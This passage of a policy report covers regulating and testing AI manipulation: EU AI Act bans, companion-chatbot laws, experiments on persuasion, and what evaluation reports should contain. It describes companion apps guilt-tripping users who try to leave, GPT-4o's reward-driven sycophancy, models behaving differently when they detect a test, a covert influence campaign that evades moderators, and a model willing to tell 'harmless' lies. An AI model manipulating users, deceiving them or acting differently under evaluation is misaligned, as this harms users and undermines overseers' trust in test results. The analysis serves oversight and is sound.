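The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If a shop really had only two lamps left, telling customers so would be lawful persuasion, even if it hurried them.

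An experiment could show how much the false claim matters. Suppose 120 of 1,000 customers who see it buy the lamp, compared with 80 of 1,000 who don't. The claim then led to about 40 extra sales and apparently made no difference to the other 960 people. The Act doesn't specify whether that is enough. The European Commission borrows a test from consumer law, based on how an average member of the targeted group would typically react. Applying it takes judgement rather than a statistical threshold, so an authority could act without any experiment, and the developer could not clear itself just by showing that the claim made no difference to 960 people. When the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority may look at its effect on specific individuals instead.

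The last element is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. It must have happened or be reasonably likely, and must plausibly result from the distorted behaviour. The Commission's criteria include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

An unwanted €40 lamp is not significant harm. Even if the assistant sold a million of them and customers wasted €40 million, the ban would probably not apply, because the Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be material. The ban could apply if the assistant used the same lie to sell €6,000 kitchens on credit to people who could not afford them. ThePrint reported that the prohibited practices include AI "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) that push users into substantial financial commitments.

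If the assistant targeted customers deep in debt, Article 5(1)(b) could also apply. This ban requires no particular technique and no proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because the people it protects are presumed to be less able to resist. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It does not cover loneliness, which the Commission does not consider a specific social or economic situation, so a companion app that exploits lonely adults would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a).

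The Commission's examples show how much depends on harm.

| Kind of system | Could be banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | Is human-like and engaging, but unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency |
| Health chatbot | Leads users to exercise excessively without rest or water | Uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking |
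| Children's game | Uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to cause compulsive play | Supports play or learning without exploiting children |
| Financial service | Targets people in poor postcodes with adverts for predatory products | Lawfully considers a client's age or finances in order to support vulnerable people |

The two companion apps might look identical in a short test. Telling them apart could require following users for months, because psychological harm can build up slowly.

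The lamp trick escapes the AI Act but could still be illegal under other EU laws. Consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm, and the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using dark patterns. A consumer authority could pursue the shop, but neither law would have required the developer to publish a test of its assistant.

### A ban without a file

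The shopping assistant is not high-risk, so its developer does not have to prepare a technical file, declare the assistant's accuracy or register it in the EU database. If the developer believes the assistant is not manipulative, the developer does not have to publish a test showing this, or even run one.

The European Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable manipulation, and mentions prior testing as one way to reduce it. The Act exempts research done before a product goes on the market, so the developer could study deceptive sales techniques in a laboratory. The exemption does not cover trials in real-world conditions, such as an experiment on the shop's customers.

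The ban gives the developer reasons both to test and to avoid testing. If the developer finds that the assistant lies and fixes the problem, its precautions count in its favour, because the Commission considers whether a company could have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. If the developer finds the problem and does nothing, its own test results become the best evidence against it. A developer that expects to keep the feature because it sells lamps would therefore rather not know. Polinsky and Shavell found the same incentive in their model of product testing.

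### What an authority could ask for

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can also act without a complaint. Article 79 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, and the company must cooperate. EU product law also lets authorities demand documents and data about a product and obtain samples under a cover identity.

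The most useful evidence about the assistant probably would not be a formal test report. An inspector could ask for:

- chat logs and stock records from the same days, to see how often the claim was false
- the training objective, to see whether the developer rewarded sales alone
- any comparisons of sales with and without the claim
- customer complaints, and what the company did about them

Online shops routinely run such comparisons for commercial reasons, so the shop may already have run the experiment with 2,000 customers as a marketing trial. If it hasn't, the authority has to design its own. An official posing as a customer would discover the lie but not how many people it influenced.

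If the authority finds a violation, it must order the company to correct or withdraw the system and give it no more than 15 working days to do so. The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises directly, which include many that run on their provider's own general-purpose model. It can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with a formal demand for information. It must also publish the main content of its decisions on violations, so the public might not learn how a system manipulated people until the AI Office punishes its provider.

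### Would clearer definitions help?

While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that its terms were too vague to enforce. They recommended identifying purposeful manipulation by three features, which they took from earlier research:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
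- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective. This does not require it to think as a human does.
- Covertness: people are unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them.

These features are easier to test than "purposefully manipulative". The shopping assistant has an incentive, because its developer rewarded it for sales. An inspector could examine intent by checking when the assistant makes false claims. Suppose it falsely claims stock is low in 30% of chats with hesitant customers but in only 2% of chats with those who have already decided to buy. Mistakes about stock should be about equally common in both groups, so this pattern would seriously weaken the developer's excuse. A customer survey could measure covertness.

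Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation, since people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. They also want the law to protect preferences as well as behaviour. A system could change people's preferences now and affect their behaviour only years later, when the connection would be hard to prove.

The final Act did not adopt these definitions or mention preferences. It also left out "personality traits", which the European Parliament had listed as a vulnerability and which Franklin and colleagues had wanted to widen to all psychological traits. But some of their ideas resemble passages in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines cover influence on how people form values and opinions, and they treat knowing how an AI system may affect one's behaviour as part of making an informed decision.

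Other critics think the ban is too narrow, however clearly it is defined. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, examined the Commission's original draft, which covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. Cohen objected that AI's real power is in finding each person's weaknesses, even if that person belongs to no vulnerable group. Parliament's amendments partly answered this by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques and covering unintended harmful effects. But Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, still finds the Act "critically under-inclusive" and proposes to define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". This definition would fit the lamp trick well, but the ban would still not apply without significant harm.

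The European Commission argues, with good reason, that the ban should be read narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. A ban that covered every nudge towards a purchase would threaten much ordinary advertising. These concerns apply less to a duty to test and report, which would leave the product on sale. Franklin and colleagues mention transparency requirements for the design, deployment and auditing of systems that could exploit groups, which is close to such a duty, but they do not call for published test results.

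In July 2026, EU legislators left both manipulation bans unchanged but added a ban that is easier to test, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The amending law applies the new ban from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Providers may not sell a system, even one meant for other purposes, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards against them are inadequate. An inspector can check this by trying to make the images. A similar rule for manipulation would be harder to apply, because the inspector would have to reproduce a change in a person's behaviour.

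### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models requires tests for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks it lists. Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter describes this as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

This differs from the ban because a distorted belief is enough, even if nobody acts on it, and no individual has to suffer significant harm. If a model could convince millions of voters of a falsehood, its developer would have to consider that risk even though each voter lost nothing measurable, but it would not have to consider something as small as the lamp trick.

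The developer must put its test results in the Model Report, which the shop and its customers would not receive. A test of the underlying model also could not show what the assistant learned later, when another company trained it to sell.

### Companion chatbots

California regulates one kind of potentially manipulative AI, the companion chatbot, more directly. Its law, SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer-service bots like the shopping assistant.

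Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish the details on their website. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

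From July 1, 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data. The report must describe the operator's protocols and state how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could result from unusually distressed users or from software that makes referrals too readily.

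An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have revealed more about the product. It would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires crisis protocols and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but it does not require operators to report how well these measures work.

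## How can manipulation be tested, and what have developers reported?

A tester can check a credit-scoring system against the bank's records, which show who repaid their loans. No comparable records show who was manipulated. To find out whether an online shop's chat assistant manipulates its customers, a tester has to establish what the assistant told them, whether this changed what they did, and whether it worked by bypassing their judgement. For the legal ban to apply, there must also be significant harm.

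The part about judgement is the hardest to test. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and works only if these hold up when examined. Manipulation deliberately bypasses people's ability to reason. Both can change someone's mind by the same amount, so a sale doesn't show whether the customer responded to a good argument or to a false claim about how much stock was left.

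A survey taken straight after a chat may pick up a change of mind that fades within weeks, and it will miss emotional dependence that takes months to develop. Averages also hide differences between people. If opinions on a 100-point scale move by two points on average, everyone may have moved by two points, or one person in fifty may have moved by 100 and the rest not at all.

Testers can measure how often a system uses manipulative tactics, which Akbulut and colleagues call propensity, or how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, which they call efficacy. For the shopping assistant, propensity is the 30% of chats with hesitant customers in which it lied about stock, and efficacy is the rise in lamp sales from 8% to 12% among customers who saw the claim. Either measure could be high while the other is low, because customers might ignore constant lies or be strongly influenced by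 rare ones.

### Scripted conversations

The easiest way to measure propensity is to script a situation that invites manipulation and record what the system does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the chatbot, the simulated user sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now."

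The researchers collected 1,200 replies to these goodbyes, 200 from each app. Two people read them and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In some replies the chatbot implied that the user's departure would hurt it. In others it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

A positive result from this kind of test shows that an app uses a tactic on at least some users, but not that anyone stayed longer or came to harm. A negative result doesn't rule manipulation out. If none of an app's 200 replies were manipulative, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an app that handles a million goodbyes a day would respond manipulatively to 15,000 of them. The app might also manipulate users in situations the test didn't cover, such as when they try to cancel a subscription.

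The results of a manipulation test depend heavily on how the conversation is scripted. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports two tests of sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. In one, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The new model changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 7% for Grok 4. In the other, two users ask the same question but express opposite beliefs, such as whether aliens exist. The model gave them substantially different replies 35% of the time, compared with 36% for Grok 4. If xAI had published only the first test, readers would have thought that it had nearly halved sycophancy.

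Simulated users can also distort the result. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in conversations with real people. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently, probably better. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. Awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits covered much more than manipulation, but the same doubt applies to any scripted test that finds no problem.

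### Experiments with people

To measure efficacy, researchers randomly choose which participants talk to the AI. In Akbulut and colleagues' nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards one option. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these chats and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

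Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking a bonus on their chosen investments. They learned only afterwards that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional.

An AI grader, which the researchers had checked against 5,401 human judgements, searched the policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both beat the cards on most measures. A developer could therefore cut its model's use of these tactics by two-thirds and report a large improvement, even if the change made no measurable difference to users.

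Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups. But these are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

The effects varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, perhaps because these cards looked like customer reviews and were unusually convincing. Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested its model only on Americans discussing politics would learn little about how it affects Indian investors.

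A clear effect in a randomised experiment is strong evidence that the AI changed people's minds, because chance alone decided who talked to it. The effect is not evidence of manipulation, because honest arguments contribute to it too.

As with tests for bias, a negative result may only mean that the experiment was too small. With 1,000 customers in each group, a rise in lamp sales from 8% to 12% is consistent with a true increase of about 1 to 7 percentage points. With 100 in each group, the same result is consistent with anything from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise, so the tester would have to report no significant effect. Experiments also can't reproduce the kind of harm the law covers, because researchers aren't allowed to seriously damage people's health or finances to test an AI.

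### Facts, true and false

The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved their ratings by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

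But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 of their claims. This makes manipulation even harder to distinguish from persuasion, because a chat full of factual claims looks like rational persuasion until somebody checks the claims.

The study also found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, shifted people's views by 11.8 and 8.6 points, so test results for one version may not apply to the next. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to choose among at least a dozen candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the less persuasive GPT-4o version. Llama 3.1 8B falls far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a company could use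 the same method in a shopping assistant without any duty to test the result for manipulation.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. After they practised against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points.

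Participants could also give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which were which. If a report gives only how much a model changed people's opinions, readers therefore can't tell whether the model informed or misled them.

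When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. These figures come from one or a few conversations with a stranger, so they may badly understate the influence of a chatbot that someone talks to every day. The models were also following instructions to persuade, and neither study measured how often a chatbot tries to change people's minds without being told to.

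### What OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o

A developer can also study how its system affects real users by reading samples of their chats, or by giving some users a new version and comparing them with the rest. OpenAI ran this kind of comparison before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but still released a model that flattered people and encouraged some of their worst impulses.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

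OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT‑4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the expert testers' concerns, and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the update had a problem, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

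The trial with users failed because it measured whether people liked the model. A customer who hurries to buy a lamp because the shopping assistant says only two are left may well give the assistant a thumbs-up. When a company finds no manipulation in real use, that finding is only as reliable as the signals it chose to track.

A positive result from real chats is valuable in a different way, because it shows what happens when people use a system, and how often. Without a comparison group, it can't show what the system caused, since someone who sounds desperate in a chat may have been desperate before it began. Outsiders mostly can't do this research, because the developer holds the chats.

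OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In October 2025, OpenAI added test conversations on emotional reliance to check for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The company's account of the GPT-4o episode was voluntary, because the EU's and California's reporting rules had not yet taken effect.

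### One company drops persuasion, another adds manipulation

Ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a severe risk. Its Preparedness Framework determines which dangerous abilities it tests for. The first version tracked four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, no longer includes persuasion among its tracked categories.

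OpenAI explained that its rules already prohibit people from using its products to manipulate political views, and that it has safeguards to enforce them. The new framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it is hard to measure and often works slowly.

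The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the big change he was "definitely not okay with", and noted that OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from the list of risks it was still researching. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators.

OpenAI's rule against political manipulation is a reasonable response to campaigns that misuse its models. It doesn't help when nobody is misusing the model, as with the GPT-4o update, which flattered people without being instructed to.

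By contrast, on September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", meaning a level at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The definition doesn't specify how large a change is substantial. Six months later, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory. The April 2026 version of the framework keeps manipulation under misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A chatbot that flatters everyone by default would not obviously meet the definition.

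OpenAI has to assess harmful manipulation after all, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice.

### What recent system cards report

Developers' published tests differ most in whom the model tries to influence.

| Developer and model | What the test involves | Whom the model deals with | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, with more detail in March 2026) | Changing views on policy, money and health | 10,101 people | Changed beliefs and behaviour, with large differences by subject and country |
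| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | A word game | A small AI model | Won 8% of games |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Running a covert influence campaign | Simulated social media users | "Inconclusive" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Handling teenagers' emotional reliance on the model | Difficult conversations drawn from real use | Better than the previous model |

In xAI's game, the tested model has 15 turns to trick another model into saying a codeword that the tested model may not use itself. Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4, which won 13% of its games. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20's persuasiveness posed no significant risk, since it performed poorly even on such a simple test.

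That conclusion is poorly supported, because a low score in the game is weak evidence about how well a model persuades people with information. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, and taken together, those models out-persuaded every group of humans they faced. The game rewards a model for hiding its aim, whereas the models in the experiments persuaded people by giving them a great deal of information.

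Anthropic's test is more demanding because the model has to run a whole campaign on simulated social media platforms, including getting past their moderators. In one scenario, the campaign aims to discourage people from voting, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test. Anthropic uses a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

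According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the score fell within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the model had apparently reached the top of the test's scale, so the test could no longer separate it from a more capable one, and because the campaign's targets were simulated. Both criticisms are fair, but the model may still have crossed the threshold, and readers have no better test to settle the question. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Mythos 5.2, published two months later, again has a section on influence campaigns.

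The alignment section of the same Anthropic card includes another relevant finding, which a consumer authority would miss if it read only the part on influence campaigns. Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow a company's instructions to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the lie to be fairly harmless. The false claim "Only two lamps left" is a lie of this kind.

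OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles emotional reliance among users under 18 better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company built the test from some of its hardest real conversations, and warns that the scores do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. Parents therefore cannot tell from the scores how often either model fails with a typical teenager.

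## What should a test report contain, and what may be left out?

OpenAI warned in a single sentence that its scores came from unusually hard conversations, and a reader who missed it would badly overestimate how often the model fails teenagers. Much of the other information people need to interpret a test can be stated just as briefly. Several groups of researchers have listed what a report should include.

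McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out the most detailed list of what a test report should contain. Its 28 criteria cover tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though many would suit other tests too. The researchers explain the reason for each criterion and give sample wording, often only a few sentences. A report earns a full point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has since applied the criteria to three reports on leading models.

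*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the testers' expertise, who chose and paid them, and how much time and access they had. One concern is "opinion shopping", where a company looks for an auditor likely to give it the findings it wants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, and how much the company may remove from their findings.

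*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, uses software to collect what developers have already published, so they don't have to fill in another form. The software shows readers what is missing with notes such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The four groups agree that a score needs a description of the method and its limits, but they differ on how to treat missing information. McCaslin and colleagues mark a report down for omitting information even if another document contains it, because they want readers to find the evidence in one place. Reuel and colleagues gather information from many places and give no marks, because they want to expose omissions rather than enforce a standard. A legal duty probably needs the stricter approach, because a regulator can hardly fine a company for an omission unless the rules specify what the report must contain.

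Error rates for different groups of people matter a great deal for high-risk systems, but none of the four puts much weight on them. That item comes from Mitchell and colleagues' original model cards.

### A checklist

| Item | What to include | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact version tested, its safeguards, and how it differs from the version on sale | Results for one version may not hold for the next |
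| Intended use | What the system is for, who will use it and whom it will affect | A good score on one task may not carry over to another |
| Testers and funding | Their expertise, who chose and paid them, their time and access, and limits on what they may publish | Testers who depend on the developer may soften their findings |
| Data | The number and source of the test cases, how testers chose them, and whether the system saw them in training | An unusual sample or leaked answers can distort every score |
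| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, time limits and attempts to get round safeguards | A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard |
| Scoring | What counts as a right answer, who or what marked the answers, and how often markers agreed | Stricter or looser marking changes the result |
| Baselines | How people, older systems or a simple rule do on the same cases | A score of 60% means little by itself |
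| Uncertainty | The number of runs and a range around each figure | A small difference may be due to chance |
| Results by group | Error rates for each relevant group, and its size | An average can hide a large gap |
| Failures | Typical and worst failures, with examples | A rate does not show how serious the errors are |
| Changes made | What the developer fixed after the test, and whether it tested again | A fix may fail or cause a new fault |
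| Tests not reported | How many other tests the developer ran, and why it left them out | Otherwise it can publish only the flattering ones |
| Conditions that void the conclusion | Results that would have changed the conclusion, and later changes that call for a new test | Readers need to know when to stop relying on the report |

The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to send the AI Office much of this in their Model Reports.

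Developers have little reason to disclose all their tests voluntarily. Suppose a useless product has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If its developer runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is about 64%. A reader who sees only a passed test will take it as evidence that the product works.

### A tool that flags benefit claims

Suppose a company sells a benefits agency a tool that flags claims from people who may not be eligible, and staff investigate every claim it flags. The company tests the tool on 10,000 past claims, of which 2% are ineligible. The tool flags 90% of the ineligible claims and 5% of the eligible ones.

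| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Eligible | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 180 + 9,310 = 9,490 claims, so its accuracy is 94.9%, which is lower than the 98% a tool would achieve by never flagging anyone. Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct (27%), so nearly three in four of the people the agency investigates are entitled to their money. There are so many false flags because eligible claims are so common that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the ineligible ones.

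Because the EU AI Act lets providers choose their own accuracy metric, the agency might see the 94.9% and never learn about the 27%.

The choice of test data can also hide the problem. If the company had tested the same tool on 5,000 ineligible and 5,000 eligible claims, the tool would have flagged 4,500 of the ineligible claims and 250 of the eligible ones. About 95% of its flags would then have been correct. This figure is accurate but useless to an agency whose claims are 98% eligible, so the report has to include the share of ineligible claims in the test.

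The tool looks better, however, when compared with a baseline of random checks. If staff picked 670 claims at random, they would find only about 13 ineligible ones, compared with the tool's 180. Experienced caseworkers might do much better than random checks, so a good report would compare the tool with them too.

The 90% catch rate is based on only 200 of the 10,000 claims. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 93%.

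Reviewers had to decide which of the past claims were ineligible. If they could see the tool's flags, they may have looked harder at the flagged claims and overlooked ineligible ones that the tool had missed, which would make its catch rate look too high. The report should therefore state whether they worked without seeing the flags. McCaslin and colleagues likewise ask whether human graders worked blind and how often they agreed. If an AI model graded the answers, they ask which one and whether anyone checked its grades against people's, because models may grade answers from their own family more generously. They also ask developers to explain any changes to a published test. OpenAI, for example, made a biology benchmark harder by changing it from multiple choice to open answers, so its scores were no longer comparable with those from the original version.

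Finally, suppose that 1,400 of the eligible claimants have irregular earnings, which the tool tends to mistake for undeclared income. It wrongly flags 196 of them (14%) and 294 of the other 8,400 (3.5%), a fourfold difference that doesn't show in the overall rate of 5%. If the company then adjusts the tool to treat irregular earnings more leniently, it has to rerun the whole test, because the new version may also miss more ineligible claims.

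### Three reports on one tool

The public, the agency and the regulator need different amounts of detail about this test.

| | Public | Agency | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | The four counts, and error rates by group | The same at several thresholds, with ranges of uncertainty | All results, including those of unpublished tests |
| Data | Source, year and the 2% share of ineligible claims | How the test claims differ from the agency's own | A sample of claims and the instructions for labelling them |
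| Testers | Who tested the tool and who paid | Their time and access as well | Contracts, signed reports and any disagreements |
| Use | What staff must check before acting on a flag | When to stop using the tool or test it again | How the company decided that the tool was good enough to sell |
| Withheld | The exact signals behind a flag, and the threshold | Source code and training methods | Nothing that bears on the test |

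The agency, rather than the company, should choose the threshold, so it needs results at several. A stricter threshold might flag 300 claims, 120 of them correctly. Staff would then investigate 180 eligible people instead of 490, but would miss 80 ineligible claims instead of 20.

Reuel and colleagues found that policy readers want a clear takeaway and have little time to piece one together. The summary view of an Evaluation Card therefore has three fixed notes: what a test measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. A public summary of the benefits tool could follow the same pattern and still include every important number:

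> This tool helps staff decide which benefit claims to check. In a test on 10,000 past claims, it flagged 670. Of these, 180 came from people who were not entitled to the benefit and 490 from people who were. It missed 20 claims that it should have flagged. It wrongly flagged 14% of entitled people with irregular earnings, compared with 3.5% of other entitled people. The company that makes the tool ran the test and paid for it. A flag does not prove that anyone did anything wrong, and staff must review a claim before they stop a payment.

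### What zero failures means

Suppose the agency also wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and the chatbot must never reveal one person's details to another. Testers try 300 times to trick it into doing so and fail every time. The company wants to report that its chatbot does not leak personal data.

The test supports a weaker claim. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts would be

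(1 − *p*)^300

When *p* is 1%, this comes to about 5%. A true rate much above 1% would therefore have been unlikely to produce a clean result, but a rate of 0.5% would have produced one about 22% of the time. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. If people made 2,000 similar attempts in a year, up to about 20 could succeed.

When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring that bound down to 0.1%. A report should therefore give the result as "0 of 300, upper bound about 1%" instead of "no failures found".

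The attempts must also be independent. If the testers took 30 tricks and worded each one in ten ways, the ten versions of a trick would probably tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test would count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%. The report should therefore give the number of distinct tricks as well as the number of attempts. The bound also applies only to tricks like the ones the testers thought of.

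### The best score and the typical one

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question. Suppose a model tries each task in a test five times, with a 60% chance of success on each try. The developer could truthfully publish a score of 99%, counting every task the model completes at least once, or 8%, counting only the tasks it completes all five times.

Which figure a report should give depends on how the AI will be used. Someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network may need only one success, so a safety report should include the best result. A benefits agency needs its AI tool to be right every time. If the tool flags the same claim in three runs out of ten, luck partly determines whether the claimant is investigated.

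Readers cannot work out one figure from the other, so the developer has to run the repeats and report the results. The 99% and 8% figures are correct only if every task is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always completed 60% of the tasks and never completed the rest, both would be 60%.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for the average score, the best score, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. In their example report, a fictional model averages 47.3% over ten runs of a biology test, with a best run of 68.8%, while human experts average 62%. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the model was worse than the experts, but the best run alone would suggest it was better. When the testers gave the model better supporting software and more time, and took the best of five attempts, its average rose to 63.7%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also ask for results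 under different test conditions, or a statement that the developer did not try any.

### Deciding in advance what would change the conclusion

A developer that has already seen its results can usually find a reason to call them acceptable. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether it committed to those criteria before testing. In their example, the developer tells the British and American government institutes that test AI which five findings would count against its model, and that any three of them would raise its risk level.

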